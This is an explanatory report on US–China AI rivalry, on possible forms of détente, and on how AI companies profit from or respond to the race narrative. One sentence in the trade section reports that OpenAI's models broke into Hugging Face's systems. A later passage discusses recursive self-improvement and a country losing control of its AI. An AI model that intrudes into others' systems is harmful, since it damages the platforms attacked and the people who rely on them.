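# Would AI companies oppose a US–China détente? Their commercial and advisory stakes in the rivalry

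## The companies, the rivalry and the forms détente could take

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat it as a source of economic and military strength. American politicians and executives often describe the relationship as a race. "Whoever wins with AI wins," President Donald Trump told reporters in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). His remark reflects the race narrative, the claim that the two countries are in a contest for AI dominance that one of them must win.

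American AI companies have a stake in the US–China rivalry over AI. Some sell to the Pentagon, people from the industry have sat on commissions that advise the government about AI and China, and several chief executives argue publicly that the United States must stay ahead. An AI détente, meaning an agreed easing of that rivalry, might therefore reduce some companies' income or influence. The word détente comes from the Cold War. It described the relaxation of tension between Washington and Moscow in the 1970s, when the two governments signed arms limits but kept competing.

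### The companies

Defence technology firms sell software or autonomous weapons to the military. They are often venture-backed, and are newer than contractors such as Lockheed Martin, which have built American aircraft and missiles for generations. Palantir sells armed forces, intelligence agencies and businesses software that brings scattered data together for analysis. Anduril makes drones, sensors and the software that runs them, mainly for the US military and allied governments. Scale AI prepares training data for AI models and tests the finished models, for AI developers and the Pentagon. It fits the group least well because it is as much a supplier to the AI industry as a defence contractor. Meta bought nearly half of it in 2025.

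A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of these labs say they aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks, and the race narrative is often about who will build it first. OpenAI sells ChatGPT subscriptions to the public and businesses, and access to the underlying models to software developers. Anthropic sells its Claude models mostly to businesses and programmers. Google DeepMind develops the Gemini models, which Google builds into its search engine and sells to cloud customers. Meta puts its models into Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp and earns nearly all its money from advertisers. xAI sells the Grok chatbot to consumers and businesses, and its parent company, SpaceX, also launches satellites for the Pentagon.

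Nvidia designs the processors on which most of these models train and run, and sells them chiefly to cloud-computing companies and the labs themselves. It is the only company here with a large product that Chinese customers have wanted to buy and that Washington has stopped it from selling freely. The Commerce Department administers US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and require companies to get a licence to ship a restricted chip. In November 2026 the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence was the H200, a step below the company's best, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview covered in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

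### Advisory commissions

Companies sell to the government, and people from the industry also advise it. Congress creates an advisory commission by law, and political leaders choose its members, often business people, academics and former officials. The members hold hearings, direct a staff and publish recommendations. They have no formal power to sign an agreement with China, award a contract or change an export rule. Their recommendations take effect only if Congress writes them into law or an agency adopts them, and both are free to ignore them.

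Two advisory commissions matter for US policy on AI and China. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) worked from 2018 to 2021 under Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. The US–China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) is a standing body that reports to Congress every year. Neither was given the power to make policy, but a legislator with little time may adopt a commission's draft wording and, with it, the commission's view of the threat.

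### Five forms of détente

People who argue about détente with China often mean different things by it, such as a hotline or a halt to AI development. A company could welcome a hotline but oppose a halt, so this section distinguishes five forms.

| Form of détente | What it would restrict | Whose sales it could touch |
|---|---|---|
| Talks and incident notification | Secrecy about serious AI incidents | Almost nobody's |
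| Bans on particular uses, such as AI-made bioweapons or AI control of nuclear launch | A few applications that hardly anyone sells | Very few; frontier labs would carry the cost of safeguards |
| Limits on military AI | Weapons and command software that act without human approval | Anduril's and Palantir's first, then those of other companies with Pentagon contracts |
| Shared testing, speed limits or a pause in frontier development | When and how fast labs may build or release stronger models | The frontier labs', and Nvidia's if labs then need fewer chips |
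| Easier trade in chips and models | Nothing; it would lift restrictions | Nvidia's would grow; American labs would face better-equipped Chinese rivals |

Talks and incident notification are the forms of détente that would burden companies least. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that, according to Bessent, the United States proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that bear on national security. Such incidents may well begin inside a company. A lab would have to notice the problem and tell its own government, which would then decide whether to tell the other one. The likely burden on the lab is disclosure and some embarrassment. The size of that burden would depend on what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz (2026) found in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that neither the threshold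 nor the content of a notification was clear.

Bans on particular uses are stricter on paper but would affect little of the companies' business. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that governments first ban the use of AI to make biological weapons and only then build ways to verify each other's commitments, according to Roytburg. None of the companies described above markets its products for that purpose. A lab would still have to keep its models from helping a customer who tried, which is harder for developers that let anyone download a model, because they cannot supervise its use or withdraw it. A ban on using AI in nuclear launch would bind governments before any supplier, because the launch systems belong to governments.

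How a military AI agreement would affect contractors depends almost entirely on its wording. According to Bessent, as quoted by AsiaOne, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November 2026 that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved." Under a rule like that, a commander could approve an attack and leave a group of drones to pick out targets within it, and Anduril would lose nothing. A rule requiring human approval of every target would affect the drones themselves, because they are worth more to an army if they can carry on after an enemy jams their radio link. Pentagon policy already requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force, so an agreement that repeated it would change little for contractors, though a stricter one could change a great deal. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) presents the views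 of an American and a Chinese author on what steps the two governments might take.

Limits on frontier development would affect the labs' main business. They range from shared safety tests, which might only delay a release, to pacing (deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it), to an outright pause. The main diplomatic obstacle is that a slowdown tends to preserve whatever lead exists when it begins. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Simon Goldstein and Salib 2026) argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that Washington must be ready to use the threat of throttling to secure a mutual deal. Because this proposal combines pacing with pressure, a company could support one part and oppose the other.

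Such limits could also benefit the leading labs. Roytburg points out that a few well-funded companies can most easily meet the demands of extensive testing, verification and a coordinated pace. A leading lab might have to sell its next model later but face fewer competitors when it did. Whether the benefit would outweigh the delay depends on the terms, above all on whether the limits bound Chinese developers as tightly as American ones.

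Easier trade differs from the other forms of détente because it removes rules. According to Roytburg, looser chip controls were among Xi's chief requests when he came to Washington in September 2026. Nvidia would clearly gain, though perhaps less than the rules suggest. Bessent told his interviewer in November that there had been few Chinese orders for the H200 because China was trying to build its own chips. For an American lab, the same sale has a downside, since the chips could train a competitor's model. Models cross the border too. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said that closed American models had refused to help with the defence and that his team had used an open Chinese one instead.

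The two governments can also move towards one form of détente while moving away from another. On Monday 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. AsiaOne reported that Bessent saw no conflict between human control of military AI and continued competition, and that he said American labs had to keep their lead. A company can therefore support an agreement on military AI and call for tighter chip controls in the same week, and agree with its government on both.

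### What the two governments have written down and what they have said

The US and China have formally agreed to talk, to set up a channel for AI incidents and to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their leaders and ministers have gone beyond these commitments in speeches and interviews, and have sometimes taken the opposite position.

Official talks on AI grew out of a meeting between President Joe Biden and Xi in San Francisco in November 2023. That was Xi's last visit to the United States before 2026, according to The Washington Times (2026). Delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 but produced no joint document. In their separate accounts of the meeting, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese objected to US restrictions on their industry, so export controls were in dispute from the start. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that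 humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and each government included that commitment in its own written account of the meeting. It was a shared statement of policy with no inspections, penalties or requirements for companies.

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, published by CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, specialists considered the promise of the new channels uncertain. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that by July the two sides were planning a September session, the first of the Trump administration. Bessent met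 the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York shortly before Xi arrived in Washington, and China's commerce ministry then announced that the countries had held their first dialogue on AI. It was the first only under this administration, since the Geneva meeting had taken place more than two years earlier.

The Washington summit of 23 to 25 September 2026 left the fullest written record so far. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), used "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI. According to the passages quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries had established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed to create a communication channel for SI incidents.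 In China's written account, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue the dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Both governments announced the incident channel and faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The dialogue and these communication measures do not limit what anyone may build or sell.

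Trump's own remarks that week gave the opposite impression. He told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his talks with Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. Hours later, standing beside him, Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Trump's remarks gave no sign of the channel that his Treasury secretary was negotiating, a discrepancy that Roytburg pointed out at the time.

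In Shenzhen in November, by contrast, more was said than written down. In their joint declaration of 19 November, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, reaffirmed that nobody must ever fight a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, without a timetable (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Croucher's *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026) lists reform of the United Nations, fuel supplies and international courts as the other subjects, but not AI.

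What Trump and Xi agreed about AI in Shenzhen is known only from what they and their officials said. Trump said that he and Xi thought guardrails for AI were good, but warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi again called for human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The claim that they agreed on military AI comes from Bessent, who described the agreement on CNBC on 20 November, after his return. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that more than a week after the meeting, neither government had explained how it would work.

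Bessent also described it in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Read literally, the first would cover a single drone's choice of target, while the second might leave that choice to the drone. A company that sells autonomous weapons would have to change its product under the first rule but might not under the second. No published text shows which one Trump and Xi meant.

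## The case that the companies profit from rivalry and would resist its end

Some critics of the AI industry think the companies have a reason to resist détente whatever the wording of an agreement. In their view, American companies gain money, favourable rules and political influence from the rivalry with China, so they benefit when the threat looks large. These critics include Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim, who have studied how the technology industry has used the race narrative since 2017. Others are the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, and Roberto González, an anthropologist who has written about Silicon Valley for Brown University's Costs of War project.

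### The argument step by step

At its strongest, the argument runs as follows.

1. A few companies receive most of the gains from rivalry, such as contracts, subsidies and relief from rules that would slow them down.
2. Everyone else shares the costs, which include higher public spending, weaker regulation and a greater risk of war or accident. Each person's share is small or hard to see, so few people organise against it.
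3. The same companies know more about advanced AI than almost any official does. The government therefore relies on them, or on people who used to work for them, to judge how serious the threat is.
4. A company that exaggerates the threat may win a contract or defeat a bill, and it seldom pays a price if it turns out to be wrong.
5. An agreement with China would make the threat look smaller and the gains harder to justify, so the companies would oppose it.

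The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often defeat large groups whose members each have little at stake. Suppose a policy costs each of 340 million Americans $10 a year and divides the $3.4 billion equally among ten companies. A citizen who campaigned against it could save only $10, and would save the same $10 if other people campaigned instead. Each company stands to lose $340 million. If lobbying for the policy costs $50 million, any one of the ten would profit even if it paid the whole bill. In Olson's theory, a member of a group will provide a shared benefit alone when its own share is worth more than the full cost.

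The costs of AI rivalry are harder to measure than a $10 charge. The research institute Data & Society (2026) described how the Trump administration takes on part of the risk of building data centres, opens foreign markets to American AI infrastructure and acquires stakes in important suppliers. Its warning that this will probably be disastrous for workers is a forecast, but the policy does fit Olson's pattern, because the firms know what they receive and hardly any taxpayers could say what they pay for it.

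The political side of the argument goes back to President Dwight Eisenhower. In his farewell address of January 1961, he warned against "unwarranted influence, whether sought or unsought" by the military-industrial complex, his name for the large permanent armed forces and the arms industry that supplied them. A supplier can gain influence without seeking it, simply because officials depend on the supplier. Eisenhower also warned that a scientific and technological elite might capture public policy, and this warning fits AI companies better than the one about arms makers.

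Many American politicians once believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. The US government was able to correct this belief because it had its own satellite photographs. After studying them, US intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25 in September 1961, and it became clear that the United States was ahead. The supposed "missile gap" is a standard example of threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports.

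Government officials depend heavily on the AI labs to learn what the next model will do and how soon AI might change warfare. They depend on the labs much less for knowledge of China, because intelligence agencies have their own sources there and Chinese developers release many models that anyone can download and test. A company can therefore more easily exaggerate what AI will soon do than what Beijing is doing about it.

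### From arms makers to AI companies

González extended Eisenhower's idea to Silicon Valley in a 2024 paper for the Costs of War project. He argued that big technology companies, venture capital and private equity were reshaping a complex that aircraft and missile makers had long dominated. Cloud-computing companies had won very large Pentagon contracts, and start-ups were competing for others. Venture capital investors need a young company to multiply in value within a few years, a pressure that the older contractors felt less. Such gains are difficult unless the military market grows, and fear of China gives Congress a reason to enlarge it.

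Besides contracts, the rivalry gives companies an argument against regulation at home. The AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) collected cases in which technology companies used it. In 2018 a photographer at a Senate hearing captured Mark Zuckerberg's notes, which included a prepared answer that breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies". In 2022 a vice-president of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that a federal privacy bill could hold American companies back in a global AI race with China, which was by then adopting data protection laws of its own.

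The institute's account of a 2021 fight over competition law comes closest to the critics' point about expertise. CCIA, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper arguing that a set of antitrust bills would endanger national security. Former senior defence officials then sent legislators a similarly worded letter, which looked like independent security advice. Politico later found that all twelve signatories had ties to organisations linked to or funded by big technology companies.

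President Biden had already rejected the argument's logic that July, in an executive order stating that domestic monopolies were not the answer to foreign ones. Beijing was also enforcing competition law against its own giants, Alibaba and Tencent, which made it awkward to claim that American enforcement would give China an advantage. Congress passed none of the bills, but many opponents had fought them for many reasons, so their failure alone does not show that the appeal to China was decisive.

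More recently, companies have also invoked competition with China to seek public investment, subsidies and favourable trade rules as well as freedom from regulation, in what the AI Now Institute (2025) calls "AI arms race 2.0". The institute thinks that talk of a race also makes the leading firms appear too strategically important to fail, so that a government might rescue them in a crash. It acknowledges a large exception in Nvidia and the cloud and software company Oracle, for which the rivalry is "a double-edged sword" because export controls closed off a huge market.

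### The study of the race narrative

*When the Chips Are Down*, by Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, traces the race narrative through the public record. The journalist Liu set out the findings in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Her evidence includes newspaper advertisements, executives' essays, congressional testimony, policy submissions, and other journalists' reporting from inside the government. She compares it with Chinese plans and with what specialists on China told her. This method can establish who made the argument, when, and what they wanted at the time. It is less suited to showing whether companies led politicians or followed them, and Liu gives no count of how often each group made the claim.

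Her account has three periods. The first begins in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The plan started American fears of losing a race, and companies soon found uses for those fears. Booz Allen, a defence contractor, worked with a Washington think tank on a sponsored article in The Atlantic that compared the contest to the space race. Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave America behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier, his company had been courting the Chinese government. Palantir and Scale AI pressed for more military spending on AI, and both won Pentagon contracts. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million for 2021 to $1.8 billion for 2024.

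In the second period, under Biden, some officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. The administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Liu traces the thinking behind these controls largely to researchers, think tanks and foundations, and only partly to companies. She names the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University and the research organisation RAND, which both received money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes. The foundation had also given OpenAI $30 million. Liu discloses that the foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, is Transformer's main funder, so she was criticising a network to which her own publication has ties.

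Company leaders took up the same ideas. In a 2024 essay, Amodei proposed an "entente" in which allied democracies would develop AI quickly, deny rivals the chips they needed to keep up, and share the economic benefits with countries that became more democratic. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the free world's survival was at stake and called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power stations. Soon afterwards he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion.

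The third period began when Trump returned to office in January 2025. His officials still described AI as a race with China but changed what winning meant. Biden's team had hoped to win by keeping the best chips from China, whereas David Sacks, then the White House's lead official on AI, wanted the whole world to run on American technology, which meant selling more of it. Nvidia agreed and called the export controls misguided. Officials therefore used the race to justify one chip policy under Biden and nearly the opposite under Trump. Critics can take this as a sign that people choose a policy first and then cite China to justify it, but people who sincerely want to win the race may also disagree about how to do so.

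Several of Trump's officials had come from the industry or invested in it. Michael Kratsios had been a managing director at Scale AI, Sriram Krishnan had been a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta and xAI. Yet Krishnan dismissed the most alarming forecast available, that AGI was imminent, as a harmful distraction. His position suited companies that wanted fewer safety rules and more exports, so it is compatible with self-interest, but it shows that commercial interest can lead people to play down a danger as well as inflate it.

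### The gap between the narrative and China's plans

According to Liu, the narrative also misdescribes China's aims. American officials often assume that Beijing is racing to build AGI, but the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive national AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. It focuses on spreading AI through industry to strengthen the economy and cope with an ageing population. The five-year plan of March 2026 does refer to general AI, but commits the country only to exploring ways of developing it. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, technologies that matter because of their widespread use rather than which country gets them first.

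Liu found the same pattern in China's actions. The government has made no concerted effort to centralize the country's computing power, which she considers necessary for a serious state-led AGI project. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have said that they want to build AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Some leading Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI, and think that it will need a body to act in the physical world.

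This is good evidence against the story that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance. Ó hÉigeartaigh chiefly criticises that version of the narrative, which he says is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, 2026). The evidence does not show that the whole rivalry is invented. Xi told a study session in October 2018 that China should occupy the high ground in core AI technologies, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025). Published plans can also lag behind intentions, and NBC News was reporting on Chinese talk of superintelligence by October 2025. Companies therefore have good grounds for describing China as a determined competitor in AI, but much less support for claiming that it has a state crash programme for AGI.

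Ó hÉigeartaigh also argues, in a passage that appears in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that the real race to AGI is between companies based mainly in the United States. If so, a treaty with Beijing would leave in place one reason for the labs' haste, because OpenAI would still fear falling behind Anthropic and Google unless the treaty slowed all of them at once.

### OpenAI's pitch in 2017 and its submission in 2025

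OpenAI has invoked the threat from China for most of its history. In 2017 Sam Altman, one of its founders, warned American intelligence officials that an "AGI Manhattan Project" was under way in China, and said that OpenAI would need billions in public money to keep up. The New Yorker reported the episode, and Liu recounts it in Transformer. One official later concluded that the claim was "just being used as a sales pitch".

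If that official was right, the episode is a clear case of threat inflation. Altman cited a specific Chinese programme to people whose job was to know about foreign programmes, and asked for money to match it. China did publish its national AI plan that year, but a public goal of leading the world by 2030 is not the same as a secret crash project. The episode also differs from the critics' model in two ways. The listeners had their own sources, so they did not have to trust OpenAI's expertise, and at least one of them was not persuaded. And OpenAI was then a non-profit laboratory with almost nothing to sell. Altman still had a material interest in getting research funding, but he may well have believed that the research was urgent. The official's remark describes how Altman used the claim and does not establish whether he believed it.

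In 2025 OpenAI, by then a large business, submitted a list of proposals when the Trump administration invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan. Among other things, the company asked the government to speed up data centre construction, use more AI itself and loosen copyright limits on training data. By Liu's account, OpenAI invoked China in every proposal. It mentioned China more than 30 times in the document and promised that the right policies would help "American-led AI built on democratic principles" prevail over the authoritarian AI of the Chinese Communist Party.

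OpenAI would have wanted looser copyright rules even if China had no AI industry, because publishers and authors were already suing it for training on their work. It nevertheless presented the change as a matter of national security, as the AI Now Institute pointed out. The case for data centres does depend partly on China, because computing power limits how fast either country can advance. Wider use of AI in government might help the United States compete, and it would also bring OpenAI a large customer.

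The submission's effect is harder to judge. The Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. It promised faster construction, fewer regulatory barriers and more government purchasing of AI, much as OpenAI had asked. But Trump had already made American dominance in AI official policy in a January executive order, weeks before OpenAI submitted its comments. OpenAI was addressing a government that already agreed with it, and may simply have chosen wording to please that government.

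### Whether profit would lead to opposition

A company can benefit from a belief that it holds for other reasons. Liu concedes that some advocates of the race narrative are "true believers with legitimate concerns", while others are after contracts, looser regulation or investment returns. Aschenbrenner's fund shows how hard it is to tell them apart, because a sincere believer and a cynic who wanted to profit from fear of China would both have written the essay and then bought shares in chip and power companies.

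Better evidence would come from companies that changed their position when their interests changed but the facts did not. Zuckerberg's shift between his jog in Beijing and his testimony in Washington looks like such a case, although China had published its AI plan in between. The Diplomat's *US Tech Companies Embrace AI ‘Arms Race’ With China* describes a wider shift, in which technology executives who had favoured open development adopted the language of rivalry once that looked profitable. But much of that language followed the release of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a fraction of the training cost. Nvidia's share price fell 17 per cent in a day on the news. Because interests and facts had changed together, the timing cannot show which of them moved the executives. The Diplomat also counts the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project among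 the rewards of race talk, although Stargate is a private investment plan.

The narrative also has sources outside the companies. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, by He and Heeks, reviews the academic and policy literature and attributes the framing largely to state actors and policy commentators who see AI as vital to national security. It treats commercial interest as one of the charges made by critics. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the 2022 export controls to an earlier worry about the misuse of advanced AI in general that narrowed to China. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China, while Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Neither senator needed Altman to persuade them that there was a race. This evidence counts against the idea that the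 industry invented the narrative, but companies have still used the narrative for their own purposes in many cases.

The critics' argument is weakest where it moves from companies profiting from rivalry to companies fighting an agreement. In the years that Liu and her co-authors studied, Washington and Beijing never negotiated a limit on what companies could build, so no company had to choose whether to accept or resist one. Most of the documented benefits would survive a modest détente. OpenAI could still obtain faster permits, government customers and looser copyright rules while the two governments told each other about AI incidents. A binding limit on frontier models would threaten companies more, because it would restrict the product itself and weaken the case for building so much so fast. Olson's theory likewise implies that a company will pay for a campaign against an agreement only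 if it expects to lose more from the agreement than the campaign would cost.

The closest example of direct opposition in Liu's account is from spring 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders had appeared on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists and called for international cooperation on AI regulation. Doug Kelly, head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta has funded, claimed that Chinese propagandists were trying to turn Americans against data centres and that lawmakers like Sanders were falling for it. Kelly linked a call for cooperation to foreign manipulation, as the critics' theory predicts. But he was objecting to domestic regulation and opposition to data centres, not to any agreement between the two governments.

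Bessent joined the argument, writing that the real threat to AI safety was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. A few months later he was negotiating the AI incident channel with China.

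## The case that the companies are responding to a real threat

The executives these critics accuse of profiting from fear of China say they saw the danger before they made the money. They argue that China is building military AI and that American companies have a duty to help the United States stay ahead. Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief executive and chief technology officer, have said this for years. So have Palmer Luckey, who co-founded Anduril; Alexandr Wang, who ran Scale AI until he moved to Meta in June 2025; and Eric Schmidt, who has started a drone company since leaving Google.

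### The argument for strength

Karp made this argument in *Our Oppenheimer Moment* (2023), an essay for The New York Times. More than 33,000 people had by then signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing more advanced AI. Karp called their fears "not unjustified", but he opposed a halt because America's adversaries "will not pause to indulge in theatrical debates" about military technology. He and Nicholas Zamiska, his co-author on *The Technological Republic* (2025), repeated the phrase in a manifesto that Palantir released in April 2026. They also predicted that AI would replace nuclear weapons as the basis of deterrence, Fortune (2026) reported.

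Suppose each government would most like to arm alone. Its next choice is that neither side arms, then that both do, and its last is to be the only one that holds back. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each government does better by arming, whatever the other does, even though both would rather that neither armed than that both did. If governments do rank the outcomes this way, Karp has a good argument against a pause by one side, but a much weaker one against a limit that both sides accept and can check, because inspectors would make it hard for either to arm alone unnoticed.

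Karp also argues that strength prevents war and makes negotiation possible. He quotes the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote that "the power to hurt is bargaining power". Schelling and Morton Halperin also argued, in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961), that enemies could make war less likely by jointly limiting their weapons while still deterring each other. Karp's premise is therefore compatible with a détente that the United States negotiates from strength, but he does not say how strong the country would have to be first.

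He has also described the danger as much more immediate. In 2024 he said the United States would "very likely" have to fight China, Russia and Iran at once, and that the Pentagon should therefore develop autonomous weapons at full speed (Fortune, 2024). He thought nuclear weapons had become less of a deterrent because the West was very unlikely to use them and its adversaries might.

In an April 2025 TED talk, Luckey applied the argument to Taiwan. He imagined a Chinese invasion that American forces had too few weapons to stop, and argued that large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons would deter Beijing from invading. When interviewers ask about banning such weapons, he points out that a landmine cannot tell a school bus from a tank, and says a smarter weapon may well be more humane.

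Sankar told Wall Street analysts in February 2025 that "we are at war with China". Povolny (2025), in *Discourse About the AI Race is Devolving into Clash of Civilizations Nonsense*, quoted the remark and replied that profit was the real driver of the race. The setting supports her case, since he was speaking to people who were there to value Palantir's shares. By the summer of 2026 Sankar saw the main danger at home. In a Fox News interview reposted as *Palantir CTO says the power grid is a bigger AI threat* (2026), he said the only threat to American prosperity from AI was "suicide, not homicide", meaning opposition to data centres and a shortage of power. He thought the industry was too preoccupied with AGI and should spread existing AI through the economy, which is close to what China's AI+ Initiative proposes. He also said some of the fear-mongering about AI on social media was partly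 a Chinese psychological operation, much as Doug Kelly had said of the campaign against data centres.

### Wang's letter to Trump

On 21 January 2025, the day after Trump's inauguration, Wang bought a full page in The Washington Post to tell the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The advertisement directed readers to a letter, which Scale AI published on its website, with five requests:

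1. Spend more on AI and divide the money as leading companies do, with about 60 per cent for computing power, 30 per cent for data and 10 per cent for algorithms. Wang wrote that the government put roughly 90 per cent into algorithms.
2. Set up a task force to review regulations that might hold back an AI workforce.
3. Require federal agencies to be "AI-ready" by 2027, chiefly by organising their data so that AI systems can use it.
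4. Produce an energy plan within 100 days, with the aim of having the cheapest electricity in the world.
5. Regulate AI by sector and use, and have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop standards for testing frontier models.

Scale AI prepared data and tested models, so it stood to gain from the requests on spending, agency data and testing. Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, reported that by Wang's figures computing power and data together received only 10 per cent of the government's AI investment. On a $1 billion budget, Wang's formula would have raised spending on data from less than $100 million to $300 million. None of the five requests concerned talks with Beijing, arms limits or chip exports. Despite the word "war", Wang was asking for a domestic programme of spending, energy and lighter regulation, which the United States could pursue with or without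 a détente.

Wang told Albergotti that safety mattered but that "leadership is the number one goal". Albergotti thought it would be a huge mistake to dismiss such views as self-interested hype, because underrating AI could have dire consequences.

Wang's comparisons of Chinese and American spending are harder to defend. According to Transformer, he told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. In a written statement to the Senate, he said China had spent ten times as much on military AI in 2020, "proportionally". In the letter to Trump, he said China's government spent about ten times as much as America's on putting AI to use. These figures measure different things, so all of them could be true. But China does not publish an itemised budget for military AI, so outsiders can only estimate that spending.

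### A strategy based on the threat of sabotage

Six weeks after the advertisement, Wang co-wrote a more cautious paper. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued that a race to build AI far more capable than people would endanger the country that won as well as the one that lost. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and has advised xAI and Scale AI.

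Their main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, with each generation speeding up the next. They imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does first-rate research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would fit into a year. The first country to do this might dominate the others or lose control of its AI. Either outcome would threaten its rivals, so the three expect them to act before the project succeeds.

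A rival could begin by spying on the project, then corrupt its training runs, then hack the data centre's cooling or power supply. As a last resort, it could bomb the building. Burying a data centre would make construction take three to five times as long and still not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. Since sabotage is fairly easy and defence is very hard, Hendrycks and his co-authors conclude that a government should expect its bid for dominance to fail. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return.

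They therefore opposed the "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence that they attributed to the USCC. They argued that China would see the site from space and react before the project was finished. Their position is hard to reconcile with the view that executives always inflate the threat for profit. A government crash programme would probably have needed enormous amounts of data, testing and computing, and Wang's company, Scale AI, sold data and testing. The standoff that he and Schmidt preferred might postpone superintelligence, which some of Scale AI's biggest customers said they were trying to build.

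Commercial interest could still explain part of their position. As the three describe it, the project would have used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private production, to channel chips to a secure compound in the desert. An AI company might oppose that to keep its chips, staff and independence. The three instead recommended deterrence, tight controls to keep chips and dangerous models from terrorists, and competition with China through AI-enabled weapons and American-made drones and chips, which would bring the industry plenty of business. Three months later Wang left Scale AI to lead Meta's new superintelligence laboratory. That move was consistent with the paper, which had argued against a government monopoly but had not called for companies to stop.

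The three were sceptical of a negotiated halt. They thought that armed forces would want the very capabilities a moratorium was meant to prevent, and that neither side could verify the other's compliance. Better inspection would remove only the problem of verification. Yet they proposed several smaller agreements:

- The two governments could promise not to fortify their data centres. The model is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, in which Washington and Moscow limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other.
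- Each could open its AI projects to inspection. The inspectors might themselves be AI systems that reported only whether a site was complying, without revealing its code.
- They could build joint off-switches for dangerous projects.
- China could track its advanced chips as closely as the United States tracks its own, much as Washington helped Russia secure nuclear material after the Soviet collapse.

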